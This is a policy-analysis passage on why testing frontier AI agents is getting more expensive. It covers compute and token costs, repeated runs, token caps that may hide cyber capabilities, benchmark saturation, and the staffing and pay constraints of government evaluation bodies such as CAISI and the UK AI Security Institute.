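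There is some reason to expect the number of tokens to keep growing. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and that harder tasks often need more steps. A new model might run for hours on a test that an old model stopped working on after ten minutes without finishing.

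An analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points to the opposite conclusion. It estimates the longest tasks that models can complete at least half the time when their cost is capped at between one-quarter and one thirty-second of what a person would cost. The length of these tasks has kept growing even under tight caps, so the newest models' results do not come only from using more computing.

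This is reassuring for businesses that want to use the models, but less so for evaluators with a testing budget, because the caps rise with task length. If a person costs $100 an hour, one thirty-second of the human cost is about $3 for a one-hour task and $50 for a 16-hour task. An evaluator who moves to longer tasks as models improve can therefore pay far more per run, even though the model remains cheap compared with a person.

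### The same confidence about the newest model

An evaluator may learn less this year than last from running the same tests on a better model. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test no longer distinguishes a useful skill from a dangerous one, and someone has to build a harder test. A third meaning of "the same programme" is therefore that the body ends each year as sure of its conclusions as it was the year before.

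Part of that confidence comes from repeating runs. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent runs, the standard error of the estimate, a measure of its likely error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 runs and a 50% success rate, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Halving it to five takes 400 runs, which can quadruple the compute bill.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a public comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000 with one run per task. Running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Repeated runs matter because, on one benchmark, performance could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the measure was consistency over eight runs.

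Going from one run to eight raises costs only once, however. After that, costs grow at the same rate as the cost of a single run, unless the evaluators keep adding repeats. But in the worked example, that one increase would bring the programme's cost to 2.75 times the budget, so the body could afford only 36% of the programme before any prices had changed.

Evaluators also have to be confident that they gave the model enough computing to show what it can do. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that, among repeated runs by the same coding agent and model, those using more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. More computing may improve results, but an agent may also run for longer when its work is going well. Hugging Face cites contrary evidence from the public comparison, in which setting models to reason harder lowered accuracy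 in most runs. Raising the limit for every test would therefore waste some money, but leaving it at last year's level could make a capable model look weak.

None of these sources gives a single growth rate for the cost of staying equally confident in evaluation results. That rate is probably higher than the rate for rerunning the same tests on the newest model, because the cost includes those runs, any extra repeats, and staff costs for new tests and for checking the results.

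Waiting a year for prices to fall could avoid much of this expense, but it would defeat the purpose of evaluation. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) suggests that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, but that many people can afford to use a capability soon after it first appears. A government that waits for cheaper tests will therefore learn about a dangerous capability only when many people can already afford to use it.

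### More models, versions and dangers

The formula so far applies to a programme of constant size. If the number of models to test grows by a fraction $v$ each year and all costs grow in proportion, the affordable share falls by a further factor of $(1+v)^t$.

How fast the number of models to test grows depends on the rule for selecting them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed $10^{25}$ operations of training compute, a threshold the EU's AI Act uses as one way to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Their median forecast was 45 models by the end of 2025 and 165 by the end of 2028. These medians imply that yearly additions rise from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. But if a body tests only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

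In the worked example, a 2.2-fold rise in new models over three years would reduce the share of the programme the body could afford from 59% to 27%. Even with flat compute costs, it could afford only 42%. These figures overstate the loss, because the body can reuse a test on many models once it has built it. A threshold that moves with the frontier would avoid the growth in the programme altogether, but it would ignore older and smaller models that may still be dangerous.

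The number of models understates the work of testing them. Suppose a body tests 15 models a year, in three versions each, for four kinds of danger. That makes 180 sets of tests. If developers then release one more version of each model and ministers add one more danger, the same 15 models require 300.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that a body shrinks every part of its programme equally and always uses inputs in the same proportions. In reality, if compute becomes expensive, staff can spend more time choosing which runs are worth paying for. A common way to model this in economics is to assume that inputs can partly replace each other and that each keeps its original share of spending. The affordable share then becomes

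$$\prod_i (1+g_i)^{-s_i t}$$

For the worked example, this gives 68% instead of 59% with 1.5-fold growth, and 40% instead of 13% with tripling. The larger figures are probably too high for agent testing, because careful planning can replace only some of the runs.

A body may also be less flexible than the original formula assumes. If it keeps all its staff and maintains its other spending, it has to cover the whole shortfall by cutting compute. After three years, it could then pay for only 19% of its original runs if compute costs grew 1.5-fold a year, and about 2% if they tripled each year. Even if compute costs stayed flat, it could pay for only 64%, because rising pay would take money away from computing. General inflation therefore reduces the number of runs much more than it does in the table.

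Sampling can make tests cheaper without changing the mix of inputs. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing for one large set of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, the best comparable reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task involves a long run with its own random variation. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead describes software that predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three agent benchmarks, this substantially reduced steps and tokens while preserving success rates and rankings.

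These savings are worthwhile, but most come only once, while costs keep compounding. A 3.5-fold saving on compute would offset about three years of cost growth at 1.5-fold a year, or about 14 months if costs tripled each year. A method that preserves the ranking of models may also be unsafe for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks from a scale of model capability, the ranking hardly changed, but the models' measured improvement fell by about half under two of three statistical methods.

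Growth rates also change, so the rate from one good year is a poor basis for a four-year budget. Tripling every year makes compute 27 times as expensive after three years, and would make it 59,000 times as expensive after ten, which no customer would pay for. Gundlach and colleagues note that if the cost of using the best models rises faster than prices fall, developers may have less commercial reason to deploy them widely. Prices also move in jumps. Half of the fall in Zhu's main index came in two months of 2025, when several cheap and capable models entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

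Finally, the formula compares a body's capacity only with its own past capacity, not with what it needs. If a budget began at twice what the body needed, it would remain adequate until the body had lost half its capacity, which would take almost four years in the worked example with 1.5-fold growth. CAISI's budget seems too small already. Its $10 million is 38% of the $26 million that the Institute for Progress estimated for a minimal center, and if its costs followed the same path, three more years at $10 million would leave it able to do about 23% of that center's work.

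## Why testing the newest models costs more

How quickly a fixed budget loses capacity depends largely on what it costs to test a new model. For one model and one set of tasks, the bill is roughly

$$\text{cost} = N \times k \times (T \times p + m) + F$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $k$ the number of agent runs per task, $T$ the tokens per run and $p$ the price per token. $m$ is the cost of marking a run and renting any machines it needs. $F$ is the one-off cost of writing the tasks and measuring how long people take to do them.

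### The bill for one evaluation

Running a small set of agent tests is cheap. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has agents attempt 40 construction-finance tasks five times each, for a total of 200 runs. One model used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens across all the runs. At the list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, those tokens would cost about $57, or 28 cents a run. On models with public weights, the whole set cost between $0.78 and $2.98.

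Input makes up about 97% of the tokens because the agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of $n$ steps uses $1{,}000 \times n(n+1)/2$ input tokens, or 55,000 for ten steps and 210,000 for twenty. Doubling the length of a run therefore nearly quadruples the input. Real bills usually grow more slowly, because developers charge less for text the model has recently processed and some agents replace old history with a summary.

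The $40,000 comparison of nine models mentioned earlier comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025). It took 21,730 runs in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at an average of $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running a single agent through eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

Some evaluations cost far more than these averages. Hugging Face cites a cost of $2,829 to run one agent on all the questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. That agent got 28.5% right, while a different agent got 57.6% right for $1,686. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

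Much of this variation in cost comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A large bill may therefore be partly due to a poor scaffold. Evaluators can't easily avoid that expense with a new model, because they have to try several scaffolds to learn which one suits it.

The cost of marking can range from almost nothing to more than the cost of the runs. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and the results are marked against 8,316 criteria. In Hugging Face's breakdown, the runs cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in total, and marking by a small AI model costs another $1,320. The full evaluation comes to about $9,500. Marking with a larger model, OpenAI's o1, would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the runs.

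Tests in which the agent trains its own models also need hardware. *ResearchGym* (2026), which sets agents real AI research problems, estimates over $300 for model use and about $360 for a rented processor. In MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, hardware accounts for about half of a $5,500 bill.

Published bills can also understate what a government would pay. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test how agents adapt, ran the most expensive models through subscriptions at about $220 a month. According to the paper, paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. A subscription is little use to an evaluator who needs an unreleased model or one without its safeguards.

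The number of repeats needed depends on how consistent the model is. On CFAgentBench, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 67% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 38% when it had to succeed five times out of five. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found much more stable results in *AutoformBench*, which has 341 tasks that require computer-checked mathematical proofs. They allowed up to $200 per task, so a full pass could cost as much as $68,200 per model, and they ran each task only once. To check whether one run was enough, they had two models attempt 72 of the tasks three times, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. Repeating a sample of tasks first, as they did, is a cheap way to find out whether the whole set needs repeats.

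### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of reaching a given benchmark score is falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because each new record-holder tends to be larger or reason for longer. The range, still reported in the paper's March 2026 version, comes from three benchmarks: doctoral-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. The data exclude newer agent benchmarks, which the researchers describe as increasingly unaffordable.

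Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for the largest part of the price fall, about threefold a year. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition between developers also contributed. Cottier had earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the overall fall is lower partly because they priced whole benchmark runs, including the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

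They also estimated how much of the measured progress came with higher spending. On the science questions, scores improved about half as fast at a constant test cost. An evaluator who had never raised the spending limit could therefore have missed about half of the progress. In mathematics and software repair, spending made much less difference.

A stronger model doesn't always need more computing for the same task. Of the nine models that Arnal and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 281 out of 341. On the 129 tasks that every model solved, it typically took 0.28 times as many steps as the median model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also had low costs, in its case because its tokens were very cheap. Its typical cost was about a fifth of the median, but it solved only 180 tasks. Costs rise mainly when evaluators move on to harder tasks, which they must do to find the limits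 of a model like Astra.

### What larger compute budgets change

Evaluators have to decide when to stop a run that has not yet succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI studied this choice in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on 398 tasks from five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, for nearly 24,000 runs in total.

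The researchers raised the token limit to between 5 million and 30 million per run, depending on the benchmark. When an agent's history grew too long, a summary replaced the older part. Agents could also revise and resubmit their answers, but in only half the runs were they told whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
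|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

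Computing matters for software tasks despite the small gain on SWE-Bench Pro. Testers already allow a lot of it on that benchmark, and the study less than doubled the limit. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Computing hardly matters on HealthBench, where a limit more than 600 times the usual one changed almost nothing. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

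The two large gains are uncertain. FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks, and on both benchmarks the margin of error is nearly as large as the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not. The lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use, where nobody has the correct answers to check against. The higher figure may be more relevant to hacking, because a hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

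McFadyen and colleagues changed how long the agent could go on working. They kept reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before each response, high throughout. Their results therefore need not conflict with Kapoor and Stroebl's finding that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

Results also depend on how an evaluator divides the tokens. Splitting the same total across ten shorter attempts, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and some of the newest models did worse that way, so no single token limit will suit every test.

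### How a cap can hide a dangerous capability

Hacking tests can underestimate a model's ability if they stop too early. In AISI's collection of short cyber exercises, models solved about 8% of tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. All ten models in the study were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The Last Ones is a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

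AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. If $h$ is the human time, then approximately

$$T \propto h^{a}, \quad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

An hour's work takes millions of tokens, and a week's work can take billions. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and they count as failures even if the agent was making progress. AISI estimates that the leading models can complete two-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate with 50 million.

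Many criminals could afford the larger allowance. At the Opus 4.8 prices that CFAgentBench used, 2.5 million tokens cost about $14 and 50 million cost about $280. A government that stops a test at $14 might conclude that a model cannot carry out an attack that it could complete for someone who spent $280.

AISI runs each of its 71 short cyber tasks five times. If every run used its full allowance at those prices, testing one model would cost about $5,000 at the lower limit and $99,000 at the higher one. Testing 15 models a year for this one kind of danger would cost about $1.5 million at the higher limit, or 15% of CAISI's $10 million appropriation. This is consistent with Cottier's suggestion that thorough evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. Free usage from developers could reduce the bill.

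Those figures are upper limits, because many runs finish early. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, a run stopped if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended at least 92% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, about a third of unsolved runs used up all their tokens. Raising the limit therefore costs least where models soon start repeating an answer, and most where they keep producing new ones.

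The link between human time and computing may also be weaker outside cybersecurity and software, the only fields where AISI has tested it. People can quickly do some of the CFAgentBench tasks that are hardest for agents, yet none of the three models in the benchmark's reliability comparison could complete those tasks five times without a mistake.

### Replacing outgrown tests

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put a formula to the way tests lose their value as models improve. The information that a test item provides about the leading models is

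$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

where $\theta$ is the item's difficulty and $c$ the ability of the best models. The function $\phi$ is largest when the two are equal, because an item that every model passes or every model fails cannot tell them apart. The last term, $z$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. As models improve, $c$ rises, and a fixed set of items provides less and less information.

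This can happen quickly. Esposito and Zhang note that AI systems passed human performance on the language benchmark SuperGLUE within 18 months of its introduction. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* declared it solved after rerunning one model with a better scaffold and correcting some of the grading by hand.

AutoformBench was largely solved on the day it came out. Experts with at least doctoral-level training translated each theorem into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, and another expert reviewed each translation. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the tasks in the first published results, leaving only 60 on which a later model could improve. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, already existed, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of it published nine days earlier.

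New tests need experts who can write problems that are hard for AI but have checkable answers. Esposito and Zhang studied the pay of more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a commercial platform that supplies such experts to AI developers. On average they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the rarest skills on the hardest tasks earned 35% to 50% more. Premiums of this size would raise costs far less than a yearly tripling of compute. The paper's model assumes that the cost of a useful test item rises faster and faster as AI models improve, but the pay data can't confirm this because they don't track costs over time.

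The length of the tasks may be a bigger problem, because comparing an agent with experts requires experts to do the same work. RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, used 71 expert attempts, each limited to eight hours. If the experts used all their time and charged $100 an hour, that would cost about $57,000, compared with $140 to $840 in computing for one pass by an agent. Evaluators can reuse the human times until the tasks become too easy for new models. But timing five people on a single 40-hour task would cost $20,000 at the same rate.

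An evaluation body can instead estimate how long a task would take a person, as AISI did for The Last Ones. This costs much less, but any comparison with people is then only as accurate as the estimate.

### Ways to cut the bill

The largest savings, 100- to 200-fold, are in question-and-answer tests such as HELM. That large collection cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. Hugging Face describes a later method, Flash-HELM, which gives every model a few questions and saves the rest for the top performers. Another team cut a set of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

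Agent tests have fewer tasks to cut. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, has just 89. The method behind the 2- to 3.5-fold saving on agent tests keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. It works well for ranking agents but poorly for finding new dangers, because it drops the tasks that earlier agents almost never solved, where a new capability would first show up.

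Stopping runs early has a similar drawback. *EarlyEval* bases its predictions on patterns in other agents' runs, so an agent that succeeds only after 10 million tokens may look like a failure for most of its run. Evaluators could use early stopping for routine comparisons and let the most serious tests finish.

Testing in stages is more promising for a public body. The body would give every new model a set of moderately hard tasks and reserve the longest ones for models that do well. Arnal and colleagues' results support this approach. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models they compared, the stronger model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. A model that struggles with moderately hard tasks is therefore unlikely to excel at harder ones. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on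 the test suite.

The first stage still has to test models as agents. On 230 of the AutoformBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could use tools and correct its mistakes, but only 6 when it had to answer in a single response. A body that screened models with simple questions could easily miss what they can do as agents.

AISI is also developing ways to predict results at high limits from cheaper runs. If these predictions work, they could save more money than any of these methods, but they will be least reliable when a new model improves in an unexpected way.

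Evaluators could also share more results. The leaderboard data in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) include 54 models, but only nine appear on every benchmark, because running all the combinations would cost too much. Hugging Face argues that developers, academics and auditors often pay for the same tests, and that publishing full records of each run would let others build on them. Sharing is easier for public tests of released models than for secret tasks or versions without safeguards. Even when results are shared, an independent evaluator will want to repeat some of a developer's tests.

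AI models already do much of the marking. FutureSim used a cheap model to check answers in more than 10,000 queries for under $50 per run. AutoformBench needs no judgement, because software checks every proof. The corrections to CORE-Bench show why people should still review a sample of the marks, especially when a wrong mark could change the conclusion about a danger.

### Which costs rise and which fall

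Checking for an old skill is rapidly getting cheaper, as long as the evaluator can use whichever model is cheapest. Simple question sets and routine marking are also getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly flat costs for software repairs, so it is reasonable to assume the same for short agent tests on typical new models.

Testing AI agents on the longest tasks they can complete is getting more expensive, and AISI's figures give a rough estimate of how fast. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of cyber task that leading models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is 5.9-fold a year. If the number of tokens needed scales with task length to a power between 0.7 and 1, tests using the longest tasks models can complete need 3.5 to 5.9 times as many tokens each year. Zhu found that new models cost about as much per token as the ones they replace,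 so spending would rise at about the same rate.

This estimate is within Gundlach and colleagues' range of 3 to 18, although the two come from different kinds of test. It is probably a little high, because newer models used fewer output tokens to solve tasks on four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured this. Even if costs only tripled each year, a $99,000 cyber evaluation would cost about $890,000 after two years. Staged testing could keep most models out of that evaluation, but not the few that governments most need to understand.

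Tests are also likely to cost more to build, though the evidence for this is thinner. Tasks are getting longer, they stop challenging models sooner, and AI cannot fully replace the experts who write them and time themselves doing them. Experts' hourly rates also do not fall severalfold each year, as token prices do.

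## Staff and pay

Staff costs make up most of IFP's estimate for CAISI. The same number of staff costs more each year because they receive annual raises and earn more as they gain experience. When someone leaves for an AI company, the replacement may also want a higher salary. A body with a flat budget then has to employ fewer people or spend less on testing.

### Headcount and pay scales

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A government body can recruit from AI companies, at least when it has money and ministers' support.

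CAISI is much smaller. Its $10 million appropriation would pay for about 28 technical employees if CAISI spent it on nothing else, based on IFP's figure of about $350,000 for the full cost of each. The 34 posts that NIST requested for fiscal 2027 would therefore more than double the staff.

The $350,000 is an approximation. IFP took its multiplier for benefits and running costs from NIST's budget figures and applied the same $195,200 salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

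NIST has its own pay bands instead of the General Schedule, the graded scale for most federal office staff. FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) lists a February 2026 CAISI vacancy with a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The post covers two bands, which run from $121,785 to $187,093 and from $169,279 to $197,200 in NIST's 2026 pay chart for Washington (NIST, 2026).

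The $197,200 pay ceiling equals the top General Schedule salary in Washington, and it narrows pay differences among senior staff. NIST's system normally pays supervisors more, but in the highest band the minimum and maximum for a division chief are both $197,200, and a senior engineer who manages nobody can earn the same amount.

Annual pay awards have done little to raise this ceiling. According to the Federal Register (2026), the president authorised a 1% rise for January 2026 and kept the extra percentages for expensive cities at their 2025 levels. Seniority can add more than that to the payroll, even with no change in headcount. An employee who starts at the bottom of the lower band can receive raises totalling 54% before reaching its top.

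Small pay raises help a fixed budget last longer but make vacancies harder to fill. If private salaries rise by 4% while CAISI's rise by 1%, the center saves money each year but becomes a less attractive employer.

### Ways around the ordinary rules

Congress and federal personnel officials have created several exceptions for jobs that agencies struggle to fill. These exceptions address different problems, and only some raise pay.

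CAISI used direct-hire authority for its February vacancy, citing a "severe shortage of candidates". NIST says this authority lets it hire without rating and ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans. This makes it faster to choose a qualified person, but the salary stays within the normal bands. The appointment can last up to four years without another competition. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. Someone deciding whether to leave a secure job at an AI company may find the trial as off-putting as the salary.

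IFP recommends two ways to pay senior researchers and team leaders above the General Schedule ceiling. CAISI could use NIST's authority to create senior scientific and professional posts, or it could hire through the "excepted service", a category of federal jobs outside the standard competitive hiring process. These routes could help CAISI hire a few leaders, but the higher salaries would still come out of the same appropriation.

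NIST can also pay experts by the day. Its *2026 expert and consultant daily wages* (2026) gives a range of $484 to $630 a day for the most senior of three grades. Managers can justify a higher rate to match what the person earns privately. Daily pay suits a chemist who reviews questions for two weeks better than an engineer who maintains the testing software all year.

### Competition with AI companies

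The pay gap depends on whom CAISI wants to hire. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) cites average US salaries for deep-learning software engineers of $150,000 and $182,000, from two job sites. NIST's pay bands cover both figures, so it can compete for an average engineer in this field.

Pay at the leading AI companies differs from pay in the wider market. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000 and calls this a fraction of what industry offers "even to median AI talent". That is hard to reconcile with the averages from the job sites unless "AI talent" means people whom the leading developers would hire. Those developers also give employees shares, which a salary average can leave out.

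Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported more resources for CAISI at a hearing in July 2026. FedScoop reports that he said government struggles to recruit in general, and struggles more to recruit testing experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could bring in very able people for "tours of duty". Kratsios had his own connection to the center. In October, CNA relayed a report that about six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited him and the national cyber director to help manage it.

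Short tours help in a field where skills date quickly, because each new arrival knows how current models work. They also reduce working time. If each employee stays two years, spends the first three months learning the job and leaves a four-month vacancy, the post provides 21 months of full work in every 28, or 75%. With four-year tours the share rises to 87%. The vacancies save some salary, but testing of a new model cannot always be delayed until the next recruit arrives.

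Money is only part of CAISI's difficulty in keeping people. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* describes departures from the center and the loss of two directors in 2026. In April, the administration hired the first and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. A higher salary might not have kept either of them. The halt on publishing research may also discourage scientists who want others to see and use their work.

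### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why live performance kept getting more expensive. A string quartet needs the same four players and the same half-hour to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes far more in an hour. Factories can raise wages as output grows, so orchestras have to raise wages too or eventually lose musicians to other jobs, even though the musicians play no more music than before. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which wages in labour-heavy work follow wages in sectors where productivity grows faster.

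If pay grows by a fraction $w$ each year and the number of tests per employee grows by a fraction $a$, the staff cost of one test after $t$ years, compared with the start, is

$$\left(\frac{1+w}{1+a}\right)^t$$

If pay rises 4% a year and output per employee stays the same, a test costs 12% more after three years. If output per employee also rises 10% a year, the test costs 15% less.

Some evaluation work closely resembles the quartet. Timing an expert on an eight-hour task takes up to eight hours of the expert's time, and some studies require human volunteers. IFP also cites the work of reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it reached an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

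Other work is more like the work in the factory. Software can already run tests and do much of the marking, and AI tools can help engineers write the code that connects a model to a test. If such tools made 60% of an evaluator's work five times as fast and left the rest unchanged, output per person would almost double. But even if that 60% took no time, output per person could only reach 2.5 times its old level, because people would still do the other 40%.

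The work also grows as models improve. Suppose reading records of agent runs takes 10% of evaluators' time, and the records triple in length each year. After two years the same number of tests would need 80% more staff time, unless software did more of the reading.

Baumol's explanation also fits pay imperfectly. It assumes that employers in slow-growing sectors raise wages to keep their staff, but CAISI can do this only up to the federal pay ceiling. Above that, competition from AI companies leaves posts empty or filled by less experienced people, and the payroll may not rise. A legislator who looked only at the payroll could therefore miss the staffing problem.

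### Posts lost under a flat budget

Suppose a body has a flat $10 million a year and sets aside $2.5 million of it for computing, the same quarter as in the earlier worked example. At IFP's $350,000 per person, the remaining $7.5 million pays for 21.4 full-time posts. If the cost of each post rises by 4% a year, it reaches about $394,000 after three years:

$$\frac{\$7.5\text{m}}{\$350{,}000 \times 1.04^3} \approx 19.0$$

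The body has lost 2.4 posts, or 11% of its staff, without any cut to its budget.

| What happens to costs | Posts after three years |
|---|---|
| Computing stays at $2.5m; each post costs 1% more a year | 20.8 |
| Computing stays at $2.5m; each post costs 4% more a year | 19.0 |
| Computing stays at $2.5m; each post costs 8% more a year | 17.0 |
| The body keeps buying enough computing for the same tests, at 1.5 times the cost each year; each post costs 4% more a year | 4.0 |

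The last row depends on what "protecting" compute means. If the body protects the amount it spends on compute, it loses a few posts and can run fewer tests. If it protects the number of tests, computing costs $8.4 million by the third year and leaves too little to employ the people who would design the tests and interpret the results. A real body would change course long before then, but pay awards clearly put less pressure on the budget than computing costs do.

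Raising salaries once to compete for staff can cost more than three years of pay awards. Raising everyone's pay from $195,200 to $250,000, with other costs per person unchanged, would immediately cut the number of posts from 21.4 to 18.5. This might still be worthwhile if the better-paid staff could do work that staff hired at the lower salary could not.

Losing two or three posts also harms a small team more than the same percentage cut would harm a large one. A body with 21 people may have only one chemist, and if it loses that post, chemical testing stops. AISI has more room to adjust, but rising costs would reduce its staff by the same proportion. If the cost of each post rose 4% a year, its flat staff budget would pay for 11% fewer people in 2029/30 than in 2026/27, not counting the money that ministers added in October 2026.

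### Estimating staff from other industries

Stein and colleagues made an early attempt to estimate how many people a public evaluator of AI needs. They studied nine systems of safety checks and audits, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies did more of the checking themselves, and employed more people to do it, where the possible harm was large, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and the companies' claims expensive to verify.

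The researchers counted the staff who did this work at each regulator, divided by the industry's revenue, and multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI revenue in 2024.

| Activity | Public staff counted | Staff per $1bn of revenue | Scaled to a $25bn AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 14 | 250–400 |
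| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |

They concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff if advanced AI proved about as dangerous and as concentrated as the industries with the most public checking. They estimated that 70% to 90% of the relevant staff at the medical-device and aviation regulators were technical specialists.

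The result ranges from under 30 to 2,000 depending on the industry chosen. The inputs are also weak. Regulators rarely publish how many people work on audits, so Stein and colleagues often assumed that an office divided its staff equally among its listed duties. The highest result, for nuclear cybersecurity, uses the least reliable figures. The researchers estimated the industry's American revenue at $0.36 billion from a series of assumed market shares. Dividing their count of 36 staff by that revenue gives 100 per billion dollars, but their table lists 67. For company accounts, they counted two officials at the securities regulator who oversee a separate audit board, but left out the board's own inspectors.

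Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the amount of testing. If AI companies' sales grew tenfold, the aviation comparison would imply 6,000 to 9,000 staff, even if developers released no more models. The study also describes how regulators are staffed without measuring how well they do their jobs, so using it to staff a new regulator could repeat an old one's understaffing.

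To check the result, the researchers asked specialists how many people it would take to audit one advanced model. Eleven replied, from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits. They estimated that, if the risks proved serious, an audit in the next one to three years would need 10 to 100 people for a month on each of four jobs: expert attempts to misuse the model, tests of its hidden abilities, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects. Judging the evidence and managing the project would add 5 to 25 people for a month.

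Together these total 45 to 425 months of work per model, or about 4 to 35 full-time staff for a year. A body that tested 15 models a year would need roughly 56 to 530 people, though it could save time by reusing tests. Even the low end is about twice the number of people CAISI's appropriation could employ. The estimates date from the first half of 2024, before agents took over much of the testing effort, and the respondents stressed how uncertain their estimates were. The tasks on IFP's more recent list would require roughly 150 people, not counting support staff, which falls inside the range scaled from medical devices.

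### Borrowed staff and outside money

An evaluation body can add people without paying their full salaries. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits. Other federal agencies can lend employees and keep paying them. IFP considers both to be stopgaps that would not be enough even for a minimal CAISI. The lending employer can also recall its staff when it needs them, perhaps in the middle of a test.

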